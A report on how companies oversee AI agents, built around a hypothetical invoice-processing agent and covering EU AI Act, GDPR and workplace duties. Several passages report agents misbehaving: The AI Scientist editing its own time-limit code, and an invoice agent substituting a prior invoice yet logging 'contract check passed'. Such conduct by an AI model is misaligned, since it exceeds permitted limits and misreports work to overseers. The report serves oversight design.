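# Human oversight of enterprise AI agents: what transparency and monitoring require in practice

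## What an enterprise agent does and what overseeing it involves

Human oversight of AI agents is the work people do to direct, watch, correct and stop software that acts on an organisation's behalf. An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that can read or change other systems. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text and commands. The tools carry out those commands, for example by opening a contract or changing a supplier's bank details. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software, sort IT requests and process bills. An agent usually involves two organisations: the provider, which builds the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. An overseer is a person whose job is to watch, approve, correct or stop what the agent does.

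A lot of office automation is not agentic in this sense. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies that adopt agents, distinguishes agents from automation by whether someone has fixed the steps in advance. A payment run that follows the same script every night is automation, however complicated the script. An agent gets a goal and some limits, and works out the steps itself. Most company systems mix the two, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

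### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical company uses an accounts-payable agent to process its suppliers' bills. The agent reads each invoice, checks it against the supplier's contract and the company's payment policy, and prepares the payment. It handles 1,000 invoices a day.

Microsoft sells a real agent with a narrower job. It takes PDF invoices from a mailbox, identifies the supplier, suggests how to book each line and drafts a purchase invoice in the accounting system. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the product does not match invoices to purchase orders or look for anomalies, and it processes at most 500 invoices a day. The invented agent handles twice that volume and is much more directly involved in payments.

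IMDA breaks an agent into components, all of which the invoice agent has. The model reads the invoice and plans what to do next. Its standing instructions set out its role and limits ("check every price against the contract"). Memory holds information from earlier steps or earlier invoices, such as the fact that a certain supplier bills quarterly. The tools search the contract archive, look up supplier records and write payments into the payment system. Protocols are the shared formats through which the model and tools exchange requests. The controls around these components are access rights, automatic checks that block or flag an action, and points where a person must give approval. Logs record what happened.

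These parts work in a loop. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, divides each turn of the loop into five steps. The agent observes its surroundings, retrieves relevant memory, proposes an action, puts the proposal through whatever checks exist, and executes it. Execution changes both the outside systems and the memory, and the next turn starts from there, so an early mistake tends to affect later turns. If the agent attaches an invoice to the wrong supplier in its second turn, every later lookup will work correctly but return information about the wrong company.

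### What it may do and how much it decides

An agent's action-space is distinct from its autonomy, though people who call an agent "powerful" often confuse the two. Action-space, in IMDA's terms, is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions for using them. Autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that runs all day without supervision but whose only tool is a calculator. That agent has high autonomy and a small action-space, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback is the opposite.

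For the invoice agent these are separate settings. The company can remove the tool that writes payments, so that the agent cannot move money by mistake, however freely it plans. Or it can leave the tool in place and make the agent follow a fixed procedure. Microsoft relies heavily on a narrow action space. Its agent chooses its own route through the accounting screens, but Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* says the agent creates only drafts and never posts an invoice without human approval.

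IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement. The right-hand column applies them to the invented agent.

| Level | What the person does | With the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk confirms each lookup and each entry |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps; can pause the agent or take over at any time | A clerk approves every payment and can rewrite it |
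| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures | A clerk sees payments above a set amount, and invoices the agent could not resolve |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing during the run; may audit later | Payments go out and someone checks a sample |

The volume of actions quickly limits how many a person can approve in advance. If an agent handles 1,000 invoices a day, each invoice takes six actions, and a careful look at one action takes 30 seconds, then approving every action takes 50 hours a day. Approving only the payments takes a little over eight hours, a full day's work for one clerk. If the clerk reviews only the largest 5 per cent of payments, the work takes 25 minutes, but 950 payments a day go out without prior review.

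IMDA adapted its levels from Feng, McDonald and Zhang, whose five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their scale covers a wider range than IMDA's, from a user who does the planning and gets the agent's help on request to one who can read activity logs but has no control beyond an emergency off-switch. They mainly argue that the level is a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. A developer can also change the level later. For example, Microsoft requires a person to do certain reviews in the preview release of its payables agent, but intends to make them optional over time, depending on configuration.

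### One invoice from goal to payment

Passi and Singh (2026) write in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, that people delegate action to ordinary tools, but delegate both action and discretion to agents. Discretion here means the judgement about which procedure to follow. Passi and Singh call the resulting gap between what someone asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap".

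Suppose that an office-cleaning firm invoices the invented company for €12,000 when the contract price is €11,500, and that the firm has overcharged by the same €500 for months.

The agent's assigned goal is "pay valid invoices on time". "Valid" could mean that the supplier exists and the form is complete, or that the price agrees with the contract. Anyone in the accounts department would know which meaning applies, but the model may misinterpret it. IMDA counts such misreadings of intent among the ways planning fails.

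The agent then makes a plan: read the invoice, identify the supplier, find the contract, compare prices, apply the payment policy, and prepare the payment. A plan can omit a step and still look sensible. This one does not check that the bank account on the invoice matches the one in the supplier record. A plan that starts out complete can also drift during the run.

During execution, an agent can call the wrong tool, call a tool that does not exist, or give the right tool the wrong input. Microsoft warns that its own agent can match an invoice to the wrong supplier. In the cleaning case, the contract is a scan that the archive tool cannot read. The agent should stop and ask. Instead, it looks for another document to compare with, finds last month's invoice from the same firm, also for €12,000, and records a match. It then prepares a payment that is €500 too high, with the note "contract check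 passed" and no error message.

Real agents do improvise like this. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit by editing the code, when it should have made the experiments faster.

### What an overseer needs, and when

Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight. Knowledge means overseers understand what the agent can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail. Observation means they can see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps, the information it retrieves and how it uses tools, as well as the result. Control means they can direct the work, for instance by limiting tools and data or requiring confirmation before certain actions. Intervention means stepping in early enough to help, by pausing the agent, redirecting it, rolling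 back its changes or shutting it down.

Intervention depends on the other three. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define oversight as monitoring plus intervening, and argue that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise the need and have enough control to act on it. Otherwise, they warn, the organisation gets an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Both works offer frameworks but don't measure whether deployments that meet the conditions do less damage, so the case for the conditions rests mostly on what happens when one is missing.

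The cleaning invoice makes that easy to try. Put a stop button on the overseer's screen.

Even with a working stop button, the overpayment goes out if she lacks knowledge, observation or control. Without knowledge, she reads "contract unreadable, compared with previous invoice" and lets it pass, because she does not realise that this comparison can never reveal a long-running overcharge. Without observation, she knows about that weakness but sees only a green tick beside "contract check". Without control, she sees the problem and understands it, but she can only halt the whole agent. She cannot hold this one payment or send the agent back for a readable contract. Halting the agent would delay hundreds of other invoices, some of them due today, so she may reasonably decide that €500 is not worth it.

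Passi and Singh found that builders of the systems they observed put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. One reason they give is that a confirmation prompt is often easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

Overseers can steer an agent before a run by setting limits and giving guidance, monitor it during the run, and audit it afterward. For the cleaning invoice, steering could be a rule that the run ends and the invoice goes to a clerk if the contract is unreadable. Monitoring could be an alert whenever the agent takes a price from anything other than a contract. An auditor could take a sample of finished payments and trace each price back to its source. Steering seems to take the least work, but an agent with too little guidance fills the gaps itself, and if somebody has to spell out every detail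 of the job, there is no longer a reason to delegate it.

It is less clear how people divide their effort in practice. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, drafted plans with the agent and reviewed the results afterwards, but they rarely watched a run live. The researchers suspect this is because the developers had cut their tasks into small pieces, which kept runs short and simple. One developer also found that an agent redirected midway through a run would not get back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

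These findings call for some caution because 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviewers also asked specifically about work before, during and after a run, so the three-stage sequence partly reflects their questions. Passi co-wrote both studies, which makes their agreement weaker support than it looks. A developer waiting for a small code change is also in a very different position from a clerk responsible for 1,000 invoices.

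The clerk should not be the only overseer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual requirements. At the invented company, the clerk would hold one payment, while an analyst would notice that overpayments cluster around scanned contracts and have the archive tool repaired.

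### More to judge than an answer

An older kind of AI system might give each invoice a fraud score. The overseer looks at the invoice and decides whether to believe the score before anyone acts on it. With an agent, she still has to judge the answer, but she also has to judge the agent's actions, such as opening a file or changing a record, and its procedure, meaning whether it checked the price in the way the company needs.

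An agent can reach a correct answer by the wrong method. In a biology lab that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The proper method is to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. By luck, that fly was close to the group average, so the result fell within the tolerance and the researchers at first believed the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the numbers. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The invoice agent's shortcut works the same way. Last month's invoice gives the right price when the supplier is honest, so an overseer who checks only amounts would find nothing wrong until a dishonest supplier came along.

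More steps also mean more chances for error. If each of the six steps on an invoice is right 99 per cent of the time and mistakes are independent, all six will be right about 94 per cent of the time (0.99 to the sixth power). That leaves roughly 59 invoices a day with a mistake, against 10 for a system that takes one step with the same accuracy. This is only a rough guide, because real mistakes are not independent and later steps will catch some of them.

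Agents ought to be easier to oversee in one respect. A fraud score comes with little to inspect, but an agent leaves a record of its tool calls and intermediate results, which Xu considers an advantage for auditing. However, that record can be too long for anyone to read for each of 1,000 invoices. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words.

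More human involvement is not always better, either. Feng and colleagues point out that when material is too complex for people to follow, their corrections may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. People also stop looking for failures when an agent is so reliable that they rarely see one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that leads people to approve requests without checking after seeing many similar ones. The World Economic Forum expects both to become a risk where volumes are high and checkpoints are frequent, as they are for the clerk who approves every payment at the invented company.

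## Finding out which oversight duties the law and official frameworks impose

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, reserves its detailed rules on human oversight for AI systems it classes as "high-risk". A deployer in the EU therefore has to determine first whether its agent is high-risk. That depends much more on the agent's purpose than on how capable or independent it is. For example, the rules cover a simple agent that ranks job applications but may not cover one that pays out millions without human approval.

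### Whether the use is high-risk

Under Article 6 of the Act, which is available on the European Commission's website, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs a third-party safety assessment, though office agents rarely meet this test. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in fields such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the invented company's invoice agent is not high-risk as it stands.

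The employment entry is the one most likely to apply to an ordinary company. Point 4 of the annex, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers AI intended to recruit or select people, make decisions on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on someone's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. If the invented company sets up a second agent to read and rank applications for an accounts clerk job, that agent is high-risk. The European Commission describes nearly the same case in *Employment*, a page of worked examples, where a tool that sorts candidates into "high fit" and "low fit" is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it.

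Human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to a Commission statement quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that a human check changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which it is used. The Act also requires human oversight because a system is high-risk, so it would be circular to take the system out of that class for having oversight.

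Article 6(3) contains a narrow exemption. A system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or preparing for an assessment. The Commission's examples include an agent that schedules interviews, one that confirms a lawyer's bar membership against the official register, and one that files CVs in a searchable database. The Commission calls the CV tool a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks, so the categories evidently overlap. A system that profiles people never qualifies, and ranking applicants by their personal characteristics is very likely profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning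 before launch and register the system.

An agent can also move into the high-risk class after it is installed, through a feature that doesn't seem like a personnel tool. Suppose the invoice agent sends disputed invoices to clerks. Sending them to whoever is free doesn't change the agent's classification. But if it starts to score clerks on how fast they cleared earlier disputes and assigns work by those scores, it resembles another of the Commission's high-risk examples, a law firm's system that allocates cases using associates' turnaround times and responsiveness to emails. The same problem can arise with suppliers who are individuals. The Commission treats a platform's ranking of self-employed service providers as high-risk, so an agent that recommends which freelance translators to rehire based on their past bills may also be high-risk.

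General-purpose agents are harder to classify because classification depends on the intended purpose stated in the provider's documentation. Hogan Lovells reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that an agent counts as high-risk if its documentation does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, and calls this a very significant expansion of the rules. According to Data Protection Report, a deployer can also become a provider, for example by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs. A personnel department that configures a general-purpose agent to rank applicants may therefore take on the provider's longer list of duties without writing any code.

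All of this rests partly on the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It also says that market regulators will start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it should record its reasons.

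### What the provider must build

The Act splits oversight duties between the two organisations. Under Articles 12, 13 and 14, the provider is responsible for most of what makes oversight possible.

Article 14 is the central one. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. It can build those measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. It must also supply the system in such a way that the overseers are enabled, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. With the agent that ranks applicants, they look like this:

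- **(a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies.** The recruiter knows that the agent reads scanned CVs badly, and can see when a batch of scans has sunk to the bottom of the ranking.
- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act names this tendency expressly, and singles out systems that make recommendations for people to decide on.
- **(c) Interpret the output correctly.** If the agent puts "82" next to a name, the recruiter needs to know whether that is a probability, a percentile or a count of matching keywords.
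- **(d) Decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** Reversal is harder with agents than with scoring tools, since the output may be an action. Nobody can unsend a rejection email.
- **(e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.** For an agent that has sent half of its rejections, a safe state presumably includes a reliable list of who has received one.

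The list resembles Passi and Singh's four conditions. Points (a) and (c) cover knowledge and observation, and points (d) and (e) cover control and intervention. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. It specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification systems, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

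Article 13 covers what the provider must tell the deployer. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, the accuracy the provider measured, the metrics it used, circumstances that could lower that accuracy, and known risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also describe the oversight measures from Article 14, any changes the provider has planned in advance, the maintenance the system needs and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs. A buyer can use these requirements as a checklist well before the duty applies. If a vendor cannot name conditions under which its agent becomes less accurate, the recruiter will not be able to satisfy point (a).

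Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let the deployer monitor operation. The article doesn't otherwise specify what they must contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply, because they miss confused roles, bad delegation and the way people exercise oversight, which cause many serious failures.

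That is sound practical advice, but it is open to doubt as a reading of the law. Article 12 expressly requires a record of the people who verified each result only for biometric identification, which suggests that it does not require records of human review for other systems. On the other hand, the article names monitoring as one of the purposes of logging, and an agent whose main safeguard is approval would be hard to monitor if its log omitted approvals.

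### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the company, as deployer, to use the system according to the instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For the ranking agent, authority would mean that the recruiter may interview someone the agent ranked 150th without having to justify it to a manager. If the company controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

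The deployer must then monitor the agent in operation. If it has reason to think that the agent poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The duty to suspend is effective only if the company actually monitors the agent, because otherwise it will have no "reason to consider" that anything is wrong.

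Deployers must keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. This duty covers only logs "under their control". Many agents run on the vendor's servers, so a company that wants to be able to reconstruct a disputed rejection should make sure its contract gives it access to the logs. The company must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, and must separately notify its own workers when it uses such a system on them.

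Some duties apply whether or not an agent is high-risk. Providers and deployers of any AI system, including the invoice agent, must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills to use AI with informed judgement. For agents that talk to customers, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026.

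### When the duties start, and the missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national supervisory authorities. The duties are largely unchanged, and Lewis Silkin advises companies to keep preparing because the groundwork takes considerable time. As a law firm, it has an interest in giving this advice, but a company that buys a hiring agent in 2027 will probably still be using it when the rules apply.

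It may not have to comply even then. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The date that counts is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a company could install an old model in 2028 and still benefit from this exemption. The design-change test is easy to apply to a machine with a fixed design, but vendors of agents often replace the language model, add tools or rewrite the standing instructions. The amended article and its accompanying explanation leave open whether a new language model is a significant design change, and whether Article 26 applies to many hiring agents will depend on the answer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

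Enforcement will also be split between the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office will supervise a company that makes both an agent and the general-purpose model underneath it. An unrelated business that uses the agent will answer to its national authority.

Harmonised standards matter because Article 14 is so general. They are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so an authority would have to prove the system unlawful. The presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the finished standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

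The relevant drafts for overseers are prEN 18229-1, on logging, and prEN 18229-3, on transparency and human oversight ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026. They published one standard that month, on quality management for AI providers, and the rest were still in development. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standards project on AI system logging, may be useful for designing logs. But an international standard carries no presumption of conformity with the Act unless the European standards bodies adopt it and the Commission lists it. The Commission has already judged that ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, does not align with the Act's requirements.

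Guidance on the duties lags behind guidance on classification. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers among those the Commission intended to develop during 2026. The May draft on classification still referred to these as future work. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency offers a *Human oversight guideline* devoted to Article 14. It refers to the 2024 version of the Act, but the Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

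### Automated decisions about people

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, people in the EU have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic rejection of online job applications. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human step in, give their view and contest the decision.

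A human reviewer therefore doesn't affect whether the ranking agent is high-risk, but can take its decisions outside Article 22. This gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who does nothing. The EU's data-protection authorities addressed this in 2018 guidelines, which require the review to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A ranking that recruiters almost always follow might also count, but the case was about credit, and its extension to hiring isn't settled.

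Article 22 mostly doesn't apply to the invoice agent, because it protects people and most suppliers are companies. But a sole trader is a person, and if the agent alone blocks a freelancer's largest payment of the year for two months, she could at least argue that the decision affected her significantly.

The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with provisions that took effect in February 2026 and give companies more grounds for making significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. In return, companies must tell the person about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so the quality of the human review is part of the legal test. The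 Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, also published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. The report is expressly not guidance, so vendors and consultants are wrong to present it as a set of requirements.

### Voluntary frameworks in Singapore and the United States

None of the four AI Act articles mentions agents. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which reached version 1.5 in May 2026, is about nothing else. It is voluntary. IMDA organises it in four dimensions:

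1. Assess the risks before deployment and put bounds on them, for instance by choosing suitable tasks and limiting the agent's tools and data.
2. Make people meaningfully accountable, which involves dividing responsibilities among vendors, managers and users as well as deciding where an agent needs approval.
3. Use technical controls and processes throughout the agent's life, from testing to monitoring and the handling of changes.
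4. Enable end users to act responsibly, by telling them what the agent can do and training them.

IMDA also acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. The invoice agent, for example, would need 50 hours of checking per day. This position is consistent with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which calls for measures in proportion to the risk, so a company can comply without anyone watching each step. The main difference is that IMDA addresses deployers who must decide where to focus limited attention, while the Act gives them very little guidance on that decision.

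The main American reference is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published in 2023. Its four functions are to govern (set policies and responsibilities), map a system's context and risks, measure those risks, and manage them. This framework too is voluntary, and it predates the spread of office agents. In 2026 NIST started an initiative on agent standards that covers security and how agents identify themselves to other systems. It also published a report on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment. Neither creates a duty to oversee an agent in a particular way. A customer can still make the framework binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract.

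### Whether people can do what the rules assume

A common criticism of all these texts is that they describe what an overseer must be able to do without addressing whether a person can do it. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes an expert who points out that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result.

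The criticism of the AI Act is largely fair. Suppose 240 people apply for the clerk's job and the company gives one recruiter an eight-hour day to check the agent's ranking, which leaves two minutes per application. She has been trained, may overrule the agent, and has a stop button on her screen. The company can meet nearly every requirement in Articles 14 and 26, and she will still miss most of what takes longer than two minutes to find. A regulator who objected would have to rely on two phrases, "effectively overseen" and "necessary support". The company could reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources.

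The provider must state how accurate the system is and by what metrics, but nobody has to state how often the overseer catches its errors, which determines how many reach an applicant. Point (b) requires only that overseers be enabled to stay aware of automation bias, and someone can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. Companies used to have to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, but since the Omnibus they need only take measures to support it.

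It is reasonable to argue that a single catch rate would make little sense in a law that covers both recruitment and border control, and that such detail belongs in standards. But the standard on human oversight does not exist yet.

The criticism fits the other rules less well. In data-protection law, the test of "meaningful" involvement concerns what the reviewer does. The Commission also looks at practice when it classifies systems. In its example of a ride-hailing platform that sets drivers' pay by algorithm, human oversight exists on paper but appeals rarely change outcomes, and the Commission counts this towards treating the system as high-risk. A regulator could likewise ask whether oversight has any effect when a recruiter has overruled the agent twice in a thousand cases. So far the authorities have used such facts to decide which rules apply, and the AI Act gives them no threshold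 for deciding whether the oversight was good enough. The GDPR is the more demanding model for a deployer that wants its reviewers to influence decisions. IAPP also quotes Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, who suggests that companies take cues from the GDPR when planning their oversight.

### Who must do what, and from when

| Source | Who must do what | Binding? | From when |
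|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12–14 | Providers of high-risk systems: enable logging, supply instructions, design for oversight | Yes | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems: assign competent overseers, monitor, suspend if there is a risk, keep logs for at least six months | Yes | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system: support staff's AI literacy | Yes | February 2025; softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
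| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that decide about people: respect the limits on solely automated decisions and provide safeguards | Yes, in the EU | May 2018 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same organisations in the UK: give information, human intervention and a way to contest | Yes, in the UK | February 2026 |
| European standards on logging and oversight | Providers: may follow them to show compliance | No; presumption of conformity once listed | Still in development in October 2026 |
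| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents: four dimensions of good practice | No | Version 1.5, May 2026 |
| NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* | Any organisation: govern, map, measure, manage | No, unless a contract requires it | January 2023 |

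## Meeting the duties owed to employees who work with or under agents

A company that deploys an agent owes duties to its own staff as well as to applicants and suppliers, and its duties to each employee depend on that person's relationship to the agent. At the invented company, a buyer who asks the invoice agent whether a payment has gone out is a user, and a clerk who approves the agent's payments is an overseer. If the agent also scores clerks on how fast they clear the disputed invoices it assigns, it manages those clerks. The same clerk may be a user, an overseer and a managed worker on one day.

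### What each employee needs to be told

Users need the least information. IMDA advises employers to tell them which actions the agent can take, how it collects and uses their data, and whom to contact if it malfunctions or they are unhappy with a decision. It also wants the screen where they use the agent to show that they are dealing with one. For the invoice agent, a few lines would be enough to tell users that it reads invoices, contracts and their messages, drafts payments, and cannot change a supplier's bank details, and that they should call the head of accounts if it gets something wrong.

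IMDA says employees who use an agent in their daily work should also be trained on when not to use it, how it commonly fails and how to report a wrong action. It cites Workday, a maker of personnel and finance software, as an example of good practice. Workday gives users of its internal agents factsheets, including information on what each agent cannot do. Its recruiting agent, for example, may compare candidates with a job's requirements but may not decide whom to hire. IMDA's example gives no figures on whether users read the factsheets.

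Sometimes an agent acts in the name of an employee who has never used it. *Do Your Employees Know They're Working Alongside AI Agents?*, an article on the human-resources site People Managing People, describes a case at Outbuild, which makes construction scheduling software. Outbuild set up an agent that booked customer calls on behalf of its support staff. Managers knew about it, but most of the team did not, and one employee learned from a customer about a meeting she had supposedly arranged. Outbuild now requires that employees know beforehand about any action taken in their name.

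Overseers need all the information that users need, plus an account of the agent's known weaknesses. The provider usually knows these best, and the employer has to pass them on. Only the employer can tell overseers what they may overrule, how much time they have, and what records it keeps of their decisions. At Elestio, another company in the same article, everyone knew which colleagues were agents, but nobody had decided who should handle unclear cases, and some of the agents' output went live without a clear reviewer. Elestio now requires a named approver for every action above a set threshold.

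Employees whom an agent manages need to know that it allocates or scores their work, which data and criteria it uses, and which person can change the result. The employer should tell them, even if a vendor built and runs the agent. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that employers must remain responsible for vendors' software and that vendors must also answer for its flaws.

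### How much employees are actually told

Workers and managers disagree about whether employers tell staff which digital technologies they use. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution that asks for new legislation, cites a survey of the European public sponsored by the European Commission. Fewer than half of people in work said their employer had informed them about its use of digital technologies, while more than half of employers and managers said they had. Only 18 per cent of workers had received a detailed explanation that included the drawbacks and their rights. The questions covered digital technologies in general, so the figures for agents could be better or worse.

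Most surveys about agents come from companies that sell them. Workday surveyed nearly 3,000 decision-makers and reported that only 24 per cent were comfortable with agents working in the background without people's knowledge. People Managing People presents this as the opinion of employees, but a survey of decision-makers cannot show what employees think. Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed more than 2,000 office workers in the US and UK. It found that 82 per cent considered training essential to using agents well, but only 38 per cent of organisations had provided any. Both vendors benefit if customers believe they need help with agents.

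A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 82 per cent of enterprises had discovered previously unknown agents on their systems in the past year. An employer can't tell staff about an agent it hasn't found, so the first step is to list the agents on its systems.

### The duty to inform, and when it becomes a duty to consult

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace (wording reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 26.7*). Like the Act's other duties for recruitment and personnel systems, this one starts in December 2027. The law firm Freshfields says it is not entirely clear whether the article creates a separate duty, because it refers to existing rules on informing employees. This uncertainty matters most for small companies, where the existing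 rules may not apply.

The Act's preamble suggests a separate duty. *Recital 92*, on the European Commission's website, states that it "remains necessary" to inform workers about planned high-risk systems where the conditions of other information and consultation laws are not met. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. A small employer would still be unwise to withhold notice because of this doubt, since a notice costs very little.

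A general notice to staff may not be enough. According to *Obligations on deployers*, a checklist from the law firm Taylor Wessing, the duty to tell job applicants about a high-risk system also covers anyone else the system helps make decisions about. If the invoice agent's scores help decide which clerk becomes team leader, the employer should tell the clerks about the system before it starts and later tell them that it played a part in the promotion.

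Article 26(7) does not apply to the ordinary invoice agent, which is not high-risk, but an older law, Directive 2002/14/EC, might. It requires larger employers to inform and consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in how work is organised. Each country applies it either to companies with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20. Introducing an agent that takes over most of the accounts department's data entry probably counts as such a change, and the employer then has to discuss it with the representatives while the plan can still change. Parliament wants new legislation to state that introducing any system that directly affects pay, evaluation, task allocation or working time counts as a substantial change, which suggests that employers can still dispute the point.

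### Stronger rights for platform workers

The most detailed EU rules protect people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Under Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, a platform must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. It must have enough competent people to do this, with the authority to override the system. The directive protects these people from dismissal or other punishment for doing so, while Article 26 of the AI Act gives overseers no such protection. The directive also requires that a human make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

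Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation of a decision and for a person to review it. The platform must answer the request for review within two weeks, and must correct or compensate for a decision that infringed the worker's rights.

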